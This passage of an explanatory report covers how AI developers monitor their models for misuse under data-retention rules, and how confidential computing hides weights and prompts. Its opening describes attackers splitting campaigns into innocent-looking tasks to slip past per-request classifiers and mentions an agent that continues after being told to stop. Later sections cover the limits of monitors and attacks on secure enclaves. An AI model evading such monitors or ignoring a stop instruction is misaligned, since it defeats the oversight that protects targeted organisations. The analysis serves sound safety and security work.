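Anthropic might catch this attack without the text. Even under its ordinary ZDR agreements, it keeps the classifiers' results, so it could see that one account had set off a filter 300 times. Those results help much less when no single prompt looks harmful. Anthropic's other examples are espionage by states and extortion with stolen data. In an espionage case it disclosed in November 2025, hackers it linked to the Chinese state split their attacks into small technical tasks and told Claude they were doing defensive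 security testing. Security testers routinely list the servers on a network and check them for old software, so the attack becomes visible only when someone reads the tasks together.

Agents make such campaigns easier to run. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Anthropic described an operation in September against roughly 50 organisations, in which one AI agent assigned attack tasks to others and kept stolen credentials between sessions. An agent can also cause problems its user did not intend. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) gives the example of an agent that continues after being told to stop, which a monitor may miss if it checks one interaction at a time.

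Stored text also lets a developer search for earlier misuse. If Anthropic discovers a new jailbreak on Friday, it can look for people who used it on Monday. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* lists new jailbreaks and reducing false alarms among the reasons Anthropic's white paper gives for the rule.

These are good reasons to think that some attacks can't be detected by examining each request separately. In its public explanations, Anthropic does not say how many attacks it caught only because it had stored the prompts, so outsiders can't judge how much the storage improves safety.

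### The 30-day rule and the reaction to it

The rule took effect on June 9, 2026, when Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The two share one underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Prompts and outputs would be kept for 30 days on every platform that offered either model. Anthropic said it would apply the same rule to later models of similar ability, which it now calls Covered Models.

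The rule affected organisations with zero data retention (ZDR), which had done the most to avoid storage. It changed nothing for individual subscribers, whose conversations Anthropic already stored.

Anthropic promised several protections. Its employees could open a conversation only if its systems had flagged it for "potential serious harm" or the customer asked in writing. A small group of approved reviewers would use tools that prevented copying and downloading, and a tamper-proof log would record every access. Anthropic would delete the text after 30 days unless it was part of a safety investigation or the law required Anthropic to keep it.

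Anthropic has since rewritten these promises. The current version, *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, opens with a firmer statement that by default no Anthropic staff can read stored conversations. But a flag for "potential harm" is now enough for a review, and the page gives this only as an example of when a review can happen. It no longer includes the sentence about preventing copies. Anthropic can also keep anything past 30 days if its automated systems have flagged it, for up to two years according to its *API and data retention* page. These changes are not evidence that staff read more than before, but a customer who read the page in June would need to reread it to know the current terms.

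Bedrock's customers had a particular grievance, because Amazon had promised them, when selling the service, that model developers never saw their prompts. Slack had called Amazon a trusted broker. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher at Securosis, wrote of Fable 5 that "the broker is now a passthrough". InfoQ quotes Farris as saying that Bedrock had become Anthropic's own service "with fewer features".

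The change also created legal work for customers. A company would have to add Anthropic to its list of outside firms that handle its customers' data, then amend its contracts. In the United States, a hospital needs a signed agreement with any supplier that processes patients' records. Many hospitals had one with Amazon, and one Reddit user asked how to get one with Anthropic. Another user, in Germany, called the rule a "deal breaker". A few Reddit comments can't establish how common these problems were, but Anthropic later acknowledged that many customers, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to use models that required storage.

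Farris also criticised how Amazon had introduced the change. The setting that permitted sharing went live in the same minute as the models, with no notice to security teams. Amazon had built a way to block the sharing across a whole organisation but did not announce it. Amazon's activity logs also recorded changes to the setting under a different heading from other Bedrock activity, so a bank's existing alarms could miss an employee switching on sharing.

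Forrester also worried that the 30-day period matched one in a White House order on sharing new models with the government, which it said made safety monitoring and government visibility "adjacent concepts". The match is weak evidence of a connection, because the order concerned voluntary access to models before release, whereas Anthropic's rule concerned customers' prompts after release.

Three days after the launch, a US export order took both models offline until July 1. The storage requirement was still in force when they returned, and it was the immediate reason Nvidia and other companies placed limits on Claude.

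### Conflicting accounts of where Bedrock's copies would go

Amazon and Anthropic told customers different things about who would hold the stored text. AWS warned Bedrock customers in its June 9 launch post that their data would leave Amazon's "data and security boundary" if they accepted the storage requirement. To use Fable 5, customers had to choose the provider_data_share setting, which let Amazon pass prompts and outputs to Anthropic. Anthropic wrote on its help page that data from Bedrock "stays in your AWS environment".

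The two accounts can't both have been right. Anthropic seems to have written its page before the launch, because it promised setup details for "when models become available". The page may therefore have described a system that Amazon had not finished building. The AWS post is better evidence of what customers agreed to on June 9, because it came with the setting they had to switch on.

By September, Amazon's account matched Anthropic's. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 on AWS*, HKU SPACE AI Hub's copy of Amazon's announcement, says that using Fable 5.1 required only that Amazon store the text inside Amazon's own boundary for human safety review. AWS's current guide, *Data retention*, applies the same arrangement to Fable 5 and states that Bedrock "does not share your content with model providers today". That statement does not establish whether any prompts reached Anthropic during the three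 days in June when customers could first use the models.

Today, when a Dublin bank uses Fable on Bedrock under the standard rule, Amazon stores the bank's contract for up to 30 days and searches it with automated systems. Anthropic does not receive it. Amazon's staff may read it, but Amazon's documents differ on when. The AWS page on abuse detection restricts human review to text that a classifier has flagged, while the retention guide says only that Amazon may review the stored text to meet the developer's requirement.

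The stored copy stays in the region that processed the request. If the bank uses a global endpoint, a copy of a contract may therefore stay in another country for a month. On the Claude Platform, including the version sold through Amazon, Anthropic itself stores the text.

### How Bedrock's retention modes work

Bedrock customers control storage by choosing one of four modes, which run from the strictest to the most permissive.

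| Mode | What the customer allows | Does the developer get the text? |
|---|---|---|
| none | No storage | No |
| default | Whatever the model's own policy requires, which may include storage by Amazon to detect misuse | No |
| aws_review | Storage by Amazon and reading by its staff, if the model requires them | No |
| provider_data_share | The same, and sharing with the developer | Not at present; Amazon keeps the mode only for older accounts |

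A mode sets the most that the customer will accept. Each model has a minimum, and Bedrock runs a request only if the customer's mode is at or above it. The customer can choose a mode for a whole account in one region, or for a single project within the account. A fifth value, inherit, means the project has no setting of its own. Bedrock uses the project's mode if there is one, otherwise the account's, and if neither is set, the model's default.

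Suppose the bank has set its account in Ireland to `none` and its project to `inherit`, so the project uses the account's setting. When an employee asks Fable 5 to summarize a contract, Bedrock refuses the request because the model requires at least `aws_review`. The employee gets no summary, and Amazon stores nothing. Fuentes's *How to Fix Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Error on Amazon Bedrock* shows the same refusal for an account set to `default`, with an error returned before the model processes any tokens.

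The employee then sends the contract to Opus 4.8, an older model with no minimum retention period. The model returns the summary, and Amazon again stores nothing.

If the bank changes the account to aws_review, Fable 5 will work and Amazon will keep the contract and the summary for up to 30 days. The bank will still have zero retention on the older Opus 4.8, because the new mode only permits retention and Opus does not need it.

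The bank might prefer to allow Fable in only one project, but projects exist only on the Mantle endpoint. On bedrock-runtime, it has to change the mode for the whole account in that region and find another way to stop other teams from using Fable. It can also forbid everyone in the organisation to choose any mode except "none".

The same rules apply to Fable 5.2. Anthropic added it to the list in *Covered Models* on November 9, and Amazon requires `aws_review` for it, as for Fable 5 and 5.1. Customers are exempt if Amazon and Anthropic have approved them for zero data retention (ZDR) on that model. Bedrock then also accepts the mode `none`, so the bank's first request would have succeeded with this approval. For Claude, Amazon gives the approval to customers who qualify for Anthropic's new system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards.

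OpenAI's rule for its own models on Bedrock is narrower. For most of them, Amazon stores only what a classifier has flagged, keeping it for up to 30 days for further automated checks, and eligible customers can request full zero data retention (ZDR). This keeps more ordinary prompts out of storage than Fable's rule does, but a misuse campaign made up of innocent-looking requests might never be flagged or stored.

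### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

On August 19, OpenAI previewed a system meant to find patterns across requests without letting its staff read them. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted it with Anthropic's rule. OpenAI made the same comparison without naming Anthropic, writing that "some recent frontier-model deployments" had required customers to let the provider keep sensitive content.

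In the ZDR version of Private Safety Processing, prompts and answers stay on infrastructure that the customer controls. OpenAI's automated systems check related interactions together for misuse. OpenAI was also developing a version in which it would store the text, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds.

If the system finds a problem, the customer gets a full alert, while OpenAI gets a short signal with the category and severity of the activity but none of the text. OpenAI's staff can use the signal to decide whether to act against the account. A customer who thinks OpenAI has made a mistake can find the conversation in its own records and share it in an appeal.

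The one exception is images flagged as apparent child sexual abuse material. OpenAI keeps these and has people review them, even under ZDR, because US law requires providers to report such material.

OpenAI was testing the system with a few customers in August and planned to begin a wider release and publish a technical paper in September. Even if only the customer has the keys, the automated monitor needs the decrypted text. In its preview, OpenAI did not explain where the monitor gets that text or what stops an OpenAI administrator from reading the monitor's memory.

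### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic responded on September 1, when it released Fable 5.1. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) described the announcement as a retreat after pushback from customers. Anthropic did retreat on who stores the text, but it did not give up monitoring. The Stack pointed out that customers would still have to store data for Anthropic's systems to check.

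According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the company designed Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) with more than 100 customers, including security chiefs from the largest US banks. Those customers had told Anthropic that if another company held their data, they would have to notify their own clients and rewrite contracts. Many must also follow rules about who may read certain documents, such as privileged legal papers or drug-safety reports, so they wanted their own trained staff to do any review.

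EFS has three parts that a customer can choose separately: storage in its own cloud account, encryption with its own keys, and review without Anthropic's staff. Two companies that both use EFS may therefore have different protection.

Until the system was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable with temporary ZDR for their own internal work. Amazon set this arrangement to end on Bedrock on December 31, 2026. Anthropic can withdraw the arrangement earlier, including in response to misuse, so it is a much weaker promise than the irrevocable guarantee Palantir wanted.

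Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, reported on November 24 that EFS had entered public beta. Pogorelec describes how EFS works. After Fable answers the bank's prompt, EFS sends the text to the bank's own storage, and neither Anthropic nor the cloud provider keeps a copy after the transfer. Automated monitors check a rolling window of this traffic for serious misuse, including attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and for signs that someone has stolen an employee's credentials.

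When the monitor finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a Safety Case, a report that contains no prompts or answers. The bank's security team collects the report from its storage or through an API, then opens the underlying conversations itself. Nobody at Anthropic or the cloud provider can read them, and neither company may use them to train models or classifiers.

Amazon runs the monitoring on Bedrock, and Google runs it for the version of Claude that it manages. The text stays within that provider's cloud, so the barrier created by Bedrock's model deployment accounts remains in place and Anthropic does not have to read the stored prompts. Anthropic runs the monitoring on the Claude Platform. Support for Microsoft Foundry was planned but not yet available.

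| | Private Safety Processing (OpenAI) | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| Who stores the text | The customer; OpenAI in a version under development | The customer, in its own cloud account, if it chooses this option |
| Who holds the keys | The customer, including for text OpenAI stores | The customer, if it chooses this option |
| What the monitor reads | Related prompts and answers, together | A rolling window of prompts and answers |
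| What the monitor produces | A full alert for the customer; category and severity for OpenAI | A Safety Case for the customer, without prompts or answers |
| Who reviews the text | The customer; OpenAI only if the customer shares it | The customer |
| Who pays | No price in the August preview | The customer pays for storage and data transfer; Anthropic charges nothing extra |

Storage should be cheap. A token is roughly four bytes of text, so a bank that processes a billion tokens a day would fill about 120 gigabytes in 30 days, which costs a few dollars a month at typical cloud prices. The people who read the alerts will cost far more. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* tells customers that "the alert queue is now yours to staff".

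How large the queue gets depends mostly on false alarms. Let b be the share of sessions that involve misuse, s the share of those that the monitor catches, and f the share of innocent sessions it flags by mistake. The share of alerts that are genuine is

b × s / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

In a hypothetical case, one session in 100,000 is misuse, and the monitor catches 90% of misuse but wrongly flags 0.1% of other sessions. Over a million sessions, it would raise nine genuine alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than 1% of alerts would be genuine. The bank's staff would need about 168 hours to read them all at ten minutes each. A monitor that looks for patterns over several sessions should do better, but neither company's announcement includes an error rate.

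Customers lose some features too. Under EFS, they can't submit new batches, which are large jobs sent together at lower priority, through Anthropic's API. They also can't start sessions with Claude Managed Agents, the ready-made agents that Anthropic runs. If the bank uses its own encryption key with Fable, it also loses structured outputs, which force the model's answers into a fixed format that other software can read.

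### Is it still zero retention?

Some critics say both names are misleading. MindStudio's *Anthropic's Zero Data Retention*, a post by a company that sells tools for building AI applications, summarizes the problem as "Anthropic still reads it". The older kind of ZDR kept no text after the answer was sent, whereas EFS keeps the text in the bank's storage and gives another company a standing right to search it with software.

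MindStudio's wording is too broad for Bedrock, where Amazon does the reading. It also doesn't distinguish between reading by software and reading by staff. The provider's machines have always had to read a prompt to answer it, and under older ZDR agreements classifiers read it as well. EFS adds a second automated reading, which happens later and covers the prompt alongside others. A hospital that must control which people see a patient's record can accept this much more easily than a human reviewer at Anthropic.

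The objection applies more strongly to the archive. Someone who broke into the bank's cloud account could now steal a month of its most sensitive questions. A court could also order the bank to produce them, whereas under the older ZDR there might have been nothing to produce. Many banks already log their prompts and run these risks anyway, but EFS leaves a law firm that had deliberately kept nothing significantly more exposed.

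The bank also has to trust whoever runs the monitor, who could in principle switch it from looking for stolen credentials to looking for, say, plans for a product that competes with Claude. Anthropic's rules forbid training on the text, but that is a contractual promise, and customers have no published way to inspect the monitoring software. The bank has some power because it can use its key to cut off the monitor's access to the stored text, but it would presumably also lose access to Fable, which requires monitoring.

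Anthropic's documentation defines "not stored" under EFS as not stored by Anthropic, which is accurate but narrower than many buyers will expect from the word "zero". According to the same page, Anthropic may keep flagged text for up to two years even under ZDR, and the page does not make clear whether EFS overrides this rule. Pogorelec's account of the beta, in which nobody at Anthropic can read the conversations, suggests that it does, but a bank should get written confirmation.

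Wells Fargo, one of the banks that helped design EFS, was satisfied with it: "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection." This statement is good evidence that the design meets a large bank's needs, but Anthropic chose it for its own announcement. Wells Fargo also made it before the beta, so it isn't evidence of how well the detection works.

### When the customer ignores the alert, or is the abuser

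EFS sends its alerts to the customer, which makes sense when the customer is the victim. If a thief steals a bank engineer's credentials and uses the bank's account to attack other companies, the bank wants to know and can shut the thief out at once. Anthropic says some of the misuse it has seen involved stolen credentials. But a thief who also controlled the bank's cloud storage might be able to delete the Safety Case before anyone read it.

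A customer that ignores its alerts is a harder case. Anthropic's announcement says that the customer's "people take it from there" and sets no deadline for a reply. Amazon's general rules for Bedrock are firmer, since Amazon may email the customer for an explanation if Amazon's systems detect a possible violation, and may suspend the account if nobody answers. But Amazon's page on these rules described EFS as still planned, so it is unclear how the rules apply to a Safety Case that only the customer has read.

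Suppose instead that the customer is a front company set up by criminals. A private alert would tell them they had been detected, and they could change their method. Anthropic would still have its real-time classifiers, which check all traffic, and the right to enforce its usage policy. But those classifiers check one request at a time, and the argument for storing prompts was that some attacks get past them.

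OpenAI's design handles this case better because OpenAI receives its own signal. It can close the front company's account based on the category and severity, whatever the customer says. But the design also puts honest customers at greater risk. A security firm that tests its clients' networks could lose access because of a label, even though no one at OpenAI had seen what it was doing, and would have to hand over confidential work to reverse the decision.

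Anthropic relies more on choosing its customers. It offers EFS only to organisations it considers eligible, and a large regulated bank is unlikely to be a front for hackers. This filter is reasonable, but it limits the strongest privacy to companies with the size and reputation to qualify. It also does nothing about an attacker who spreads a campaign over stolen accounts at five different companies. Anthropic justified the original rule partly by the need to compare activity across accounts. If each company's text is now stored separately under its own key, the monitor may see only one company's part of the attack at a time. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI explained in its announcement whether its system can link those parts.

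## Confidential computing: hiding weights and prompts from the machine's owner

Even when customers store their own prompts under the new safeguards from OpenAI and Anthropic, someone else's server has to decrypt those prompts, because a model can't work on ordinary encrypted text. Confidential computing confines the decryption to a part of the machine that the machine's owner can't read. It can also hide a developer's weights from a cloud provider, or from a customer who runs the model in its own building.

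### What each party wants

Pattern Labs and Anthropic set out a design for hiding weights and prompts from the machine's owner in a 2025 paper. The paper covers principles and risks but does not describe how Anthropic serves Claude. The design starts from three requirements. The model owner wants to keep the weights and architecture secret, and the data owner wants to keep prompts and answers secret, each without trusting the other parties. The provider wants to assure both of them that it can't read any of this material. A system can also protect only the weights or only the data.

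Homomorphic encryption would in principle meet these requirements without special hardware, but it was still too slow for large models when the design was proposed. Each encrypted number takes up far more space than the original, and each operation adds a little random error, so the computer has to repeatedly run a slow clean-up step to keep the errors from ruining the result. A model that uses 100 billion weights per token does about 100 billion multiplications to produce each one. The design therefore has the machine decrypt everything, and is meant to restrict where that happens.

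### How a protected server starts

Suppose a developer wants to serve its model to the Dublin bank from a cloud provider's machines. It encrypts the weights and uploads them to the provider's storage, but keeps the key in a key service of its own. The program that will run the model is not secret. All three parties should be able to read its code, because each needs to know that the program does nothing with the weights or prompts except run the model. The server then starts in this order:

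1. The provider launches a confidential virtual machine, which is a virtual machine whose memory the processor protects. As the firmware, operating system and program load, the hardware takes a fingerprint of each.
2. The processor encrypts whatever the virtual machine writes to the memory chips. The provider's hypervisor never gets the key, and the hardware disables the debugging tools that could look inside a running program.
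3. The program creates a pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key, which stays inside, can open it. The hardware puts the public key and the fingerprints into an attestation and signs it with a key that traces back to the chip maker.
4. The developer's key service checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with an approved list. If an engineer at the provider has added a line of code that copies the weights, the fingerprints won't match and the service will refuse.
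5. If they match, the service encrypts the key to the weights with the program's public key. The provider carries this message but can't open it.
6. The program fetches the encrypted weights and decrypts them inside the protected memory.
7. The bank's software checks the attestation as well, then encrypts the contract so that only the program can open it.

Some systems leave out the last step. The provider's gateway decrypts the prompt before passing it to the program, so the provider can read the prompt and only the weights stay secret. A company could truthfully advertise such a system as confidential computing, so the bank should ask where its prompts are decrypted.

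The developer can also run the key service inside the TEE, as RAND's two highest security levels require, but some current systems give the service nowhere to store its keys permanently. For especially dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service disconnected until a server needs to decrypt the weights.

### Bringing the accelerators inside

Accelerators need protection as well as the main processor, because a large model runs mostly on these separate chips, which have their own memory. Some of them, including NVIDIA's H100 and its newer Blackwell chips, have protection built in. The accelerator receives encrypted data, decrypts it into private memory that the rest of the machine can't read, and encrypts the results before sending them out. It also disables its debugging tools and signs an attestation of its own.

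This usually takes two TEEs, since the program on the main processor decrypts the data and then encrypts it again for the accelerator. In a stricter version, only the accelerator holds the key, and the main processor passes on data it can't read.

Big models also need several accelerators, which constantly exchange partial results. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe a server with eight Blackwell chips that encrypts this traffic too. They expect confidential mode to cause more difficulty for traffic between servers, but they did not measure it, so their results are little help in predicting how a model too large for one server would perform.

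If an accelerator lacks these features, designers can attach it to the main processor's TEE and use hardware to block everything else from reaching it. They can also treat the whole virtual machine as the TEE, which automatically includes the accelerator but gives an attacker an entire operating system to search for flaws. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that neither approach is fully secure. The data travels to the accelerator unencrypted, so someone who tapped that connection might read it, and the accelerator still needs its own way to isolate its memory and turn off debugging.

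### One request, and what still leaks

The bank's contract is about 20,000 tokens, or roughly 80 kilobytes. The bank's software checks the server's attestation, encrypts the contract and sends it. The provider's gateway receives an 80-kilobyte message from the bank's account and forwards it to the protected virtual machine, where the program decrypts it and the model writes a 500-token summary. The program encrypts the summary, which is about two kilobytes, and the gateway returns it to the bank and records the request for billing.

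The table assumes that the system protects both weights and prompts and that nobody has broken the hardware.

| | Bank | Model developer | Cloud provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and architecture | No | Yes | An encrypted file, whose size it can see |
| The contract and the summary | Yes | No | Encrypted messages, whose sizes it can see |
| Code of the program that runs the model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
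| Time and volume of requests | Its own | Only if it runs the service or receives usage reports | Every customer's |
| Power to stop the service | It can stop sending requests | It can withhold the key | It can switch the machine off |

File and packet sizes can reveal information even when the contents are encrypted. A two-terabyte weights file suggests a model with about a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, and the number of accelerators the model occupies is another clue to its size. Answers also leak information if the service sends them a few words at a time. In November 2025 Microsoft researchers described an attack called Whisper Leak, in which someone watching encrypted traffic can often tell from packet sizes and timing whether a chatbot conversation is about a chosen topic. A TEE does not prevent this. Random padding makes the sizes less informative but adds some traffic.

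### Cohere's encrypted vault

Cohere, a Canadian company that builds language models for businesses, sells a service of this kind called Model Vault Encrypted. Each customer gets dedicated machines that Cohere manages. According to Cohere's *Security Model*, neither Cohere's staff nor the cloud provider can read the prompts, because the decryption keys originate inside the TEE and Cohere never receives them.

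To call the vault, the bank has to install a proxy, a small program on its own systems that all requests pass through. Cohere's *Calling an Encrypted Vault over the API* explains that the proxy checks the attestation and encrypts the request before any data leaves the bank, and refuses to connect if the check fails. This gives the bank proof about the server that will handle the prompt, which Amazon has not described for Mantle on Bedrock.

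Cohere's *Remote Attestation* states that the proxy checks the evidence itself on AMD servers, while a service called Intel Trust Authority checks it on Intel servers. With Intel servers, the bank therefore relies on Intel both to make the chip and to verify it. The bank can use another service to verify Intel Trust Authority, but Intel provides that service too.

Cohere publishes the code that runs inside the vault and a build process that outsiders can repeat. The bank could compile the program, take its fingerprint and compare that with the attestation. Few customers are likely to do this, but one who did could warn the others. Some of the low-level firmware is closed-source, and for that firmware the attestation proves only that the bank has a genuine, known version. Cohere also acknowledges that an observer can see the timing and size of requests and which model the customer is calling.

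### NVIDIA's design for models on customers' machines

A bank may want to run a leading closed model in its own data centre, but the developer doesn't want to hand over the weights. NVIDIA has published a reference architecture (a blueprint that other companies can build from) for delivering such a model in encrypted form. The developer keeps control of the decryption key, and the bank controls its data and depends less on paying for each request.

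The developer supplies the encrypted weights and the contents of the virtual machine that runs them. A key-release authority holds the list of approved fingerprints and sends the decryption key only to a machine that passes attestation. The bank decides who may use the model, where answers go and what the logs contain. The hardware operator must keep the machine running but can't read the weights, the keys or the protected memory.

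NVIDIA openly states that the design does not protect the bank against a malicious virtual machine from the developer. Pattern Labs and Anthropic want every party to be able to inspect the program's code. NVIDIA thinks the parties can usually do without this if they agree on signed software, logging rules and permitted network connections, though it accepts that very sensitive deployments may need a code review. Developers who guard their code are more likely to accept NVIDIA's approach. The approach is also easier to justify in the bank's own data centre than in a public cloud, because the bank controls the network there and can block every outgoing connection except the one to the key service.

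The developer can't see the prompts either, so it can't check them for misuse. It could put automated filters inside the virtual machine, but the 30-day store that Anthropic wanted for its most capable models would be on the customer's side. The developer still has one strong form of control, because the machine needs the key each time it loads the weights. If the developer withdraws its approval, the bank may lose the model at the next restart.

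NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*, a marketing page, lists some early users. SpaceX's AI business and Dell use the technology to protect model weights on companies' own premises, and Deepgram and Fortanix use it for voice models in regulated industries. The page also lists Apple, whose own private cloud has a different design. It gives no figures for how many customers run models this way.

### How much speed it costs

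NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* puts performance in confidential mode at 98% of normal. Independent tests have found losses ranging from almost nothing to more than a third, depending mainly on the software and the workload.

In *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025), Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues at the University of Murcia and IBM tested a hard case, a single H100 that had to keep loading different models. Throughput was 45–70% higher without protection, which means that confidential mode reduced it by about 31–41%. In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026), Wang, Waqas and Smith of Anonym, Mozilla's advertising business, ran one model at a time on an H100 in Google's cloud. They advise reserving 15–25% more capacity as a starting point for similar servers. Asad and Grunseid used the newer B200,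 a Blackwell chip.

The table gives the loss in output compared with the same machine without protection.

| Test | Model | Hardware | Loss of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues | Several, swapped in and out | One H100 | 31–41% |
| Wang and colleagues | Mistral-7B | One H100 | 15%; first token 22% later |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B | One H100 | 17%; first token 28% later |
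| Asad and Grunseid | Qwen3-8B, standard software | One B200 | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Qwen2.5-72B, adapted software | One B200 | Under 1% in most tests |
| Asad and Grunseid | MiniMax-M2.7, adapted software | Four or eight B200s | About 1.5% or 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Training in-house models | Eight B200s | 10–13% |

The arithmetic itself is hardly any slower. Most of the cost comes from communication, and Asad and Grunseid traced it to particular steps. Each instruction from the main processor to the accelerator has to cross an encrypted channel, which adds about 12 microseconds:

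added time per step = number of instructions × 12 microseconds

Each step produces one token for each request the server is handling. With the model Qwen3.5-9B, a popular serving program sent about 185 instructions per step, so the formula predicts a delay of 2.2 milliseconds. The measured delay was 2.28 milliseconds, which lengthened each step from 4.5 to 6.8 milliseconds. Software that bundles the instructions together avoids most of this delay.

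Loading a model is much slower in confidential mode. In one test, data moved to the accelerator about 15 times more slowly, so a 100-gigabyte model would take about half a minute to load instead of two seconds. This explains why constantly swapping models performed so badly on the H100. A bank that loads one model in the morning and uses it all day would barely notice the delay.

Asad and Grunseid work for a company called Confidential.ai, which, judging by its name, probably has an interest in a good result. But they also published their bad results and compared the two modes on the same machine, and their best figures are close to NVIDIA's. They assumed the security worked and tested only its effect on performance. Wang and colleagues had a security feature called Secure Boot switched off, so their figures don't describe a fully secured server either.

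The training result is the most discouraging for a developer that wants to hide unfinished models from its cloud provider. If confidential mode slowed all of Anthropic's research computing by 10%, making up the difference would cost about a billion dollars every six months at the company's spending rate in the first half of 2026. The test used a single server, while large training runs use thousands.

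### Trusting the chip maker and whoever approves the software

With a TEE, the bank has to trust Intel, AMD or NVIDIA to have designed the chip well and to guard the keys behind its attestations. Outsiders can check only part of this. According to CRN's *Intel*, security staff at Google, a large Intel customer, spent five months with Intel reviewing the code of TDX, Intel's technology for confidential virtual machines, and found five vulnerabilities. Google reports that Intel has fixed them all. The review gives some reason for confidence in TDX, but it also shows that a widely used product can contain such flaws.

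Governments can also pressure these companies. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, suggests that Intel and AMD probably keep the root keys of the chips they sell. A government that could compel both the chip maker and the cloud provider might then get access to the data. The author calls this speculative. The essay also quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on the technology at Google before moving to Apple and takes a more modest view. Glaze thinks it is a mistake to try to remove all need to trust the host, and that the real purpose is "making compelled disclosure of customer data technically too expensive".

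An attestation does not show that a program is safe, so somebody also has to decide which software is acceptable. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that if the developer alone builds the program, the bank can't rule out a hidden function that copies prompts, and if the provider builds it, the developer can't rule out one that copies the weights. The best remedy is a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the published code gets an identical program.

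The developer also has to keep the approved list up to date. Suppose it finds a serious flaw in version 3 of the program and moves to version 4, but forgets to take version 3 off the list. An attacker with control of the server could start version 3, pass attestation, receive the key and use the flaw to get the weights out, even with all the hardware working as designed.

### The physical attacks of 2025

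In September and October 2025, two groups of academics published three attacks that need physical access to the server. In all three, the attacker opens the machine and puts an interposer, a small circuit board, between the processor and a memory chip.

The first two attacks worked on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, broke SGX, Intel's technology for protecting single programs, with second-hand electronics costing less than $1,000, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, used a board that cost less than 50 euros and worked against both Intel's and AMD's protections. In October the Georgia Tech and Purdue researchers followed with TEE.fail, which works on DDR5, the memory in current servers. The attack affects Intel's TDX and AMD's equivalent,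 SEV-SNP, the two technologies that Cohere's vault relies on.

All three exploit the way these processors encrypt memory. If a program writes the same data to the same place twice, the encrypted result is the same both times, so an observer can learn to recognise certain values without breaking the cipher. Intel's earlier consumer chips varied the result with every write. According to *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), Intel gave this up to increase protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte.

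The most damaging result was the theft of attestation keys. WireTap and TEE.fail both extracted such keys from Intel processors, and TEE.fail did so on machines that Intel's own checks rated as fully up to date. Someone with a stolen key can sign an attestation for any computer, including one with no protection. The bank's proxy would then accept a fake server and send it the contract, and a developer's key service could release the key that decrypts the weights. Without having to break NVIDIA's chip, Chuang and colleagues also passed off a genuine NVIDIA attestation from another computer as their own and ran unprotected AI workloads that appeared to be protected.

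The attacks are cheap, but they require physical access to the server, which is difficult for most people to get. TEE.fail also requires control of the server's operating system, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). A remote hacker can't install a circuit board, and a stranger would have to get past the guards of a large data centre. The machine's owner already has both kinds of access. KU Leuven names maintenance staff and government surveillance as possible routes for an attack and warns that it would leave no trace. The Ritual essay calls such an attack "loud" because several people would have to know about it and one might talk. Both can be true, because people may know about an attack that the server can't detect. The Hacker News (2025) reported in October that it had found no evidence of anyone using TEE.fail outside the laboratory.

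### The chip makers' reply and later defences

Intel and AMD replied that they had never promised to stop physical attacks of this kind. Intel (2025) said it would not list the flaws behind WireTap and Battering RAM in the public vulnerability register, and it kept to that position in *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations. Intel did recommend a setting on its newer processors that gives some extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM.

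The reply is consistent with the companies' technical documents, which had excluded such attacks for years. It fits less well with the usual reason for buying confidential computing, which is to protect data from the company that owns the machine and can open its case at any time.

A fix for existing chips is unlikely. Intel told the researchers that a software update can't change how the processor encrypts memory. *TEE Anchor* (2026), published in September, concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix is not realistic this year.

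The newer defences are meant to establish where a machine is and who controls it. Intel has specified a Platform Ownership Endorsement, a signed statement in which an operator vouches for particular processors, but according to the 2026 Ritual essay, Intel had not yet released the tools for it. A volunteer scheme called Proof of Cloud sends people to check that a machine is where its operator says it is, which is hard to do for thousands of processors. The essay also found that attestations from Google's Intel servers carried no signature from Google, so the same software running in someone's basement could produce identical ones. Attestations from Microsoft's and Amazon's systems did carry the provider's signature.

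This signature would protect the bank from an impostor with a stolen key, but only if the provider keeps attackers away from its own servers, so the bank must still trust the provider's guards and technicians. The TEE still keeps out a hacker who has taken over an administrator's account, or an employee who can log in but can't enter the building. Those threats are much more common than a technician who tampers with the hardware. The TEE protects Anthropic less well against Amazon or SpaceX as companies, because they control access to the machines.

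Location checks help least with NVIDIA's design, because the developer is trying to hide its weights from the customer who owns the building. That customer could keep the server in the promised location and still attach an interposer. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND's top two security levels call for TEEs that resist physical attack, which the Intel and AMD server processors in these tests did not. A developer that ships a valuable model to a customer's premises today has to choose its customers carefully and rely on contracts, inspections and locked cabinets as well as the chip's protections.

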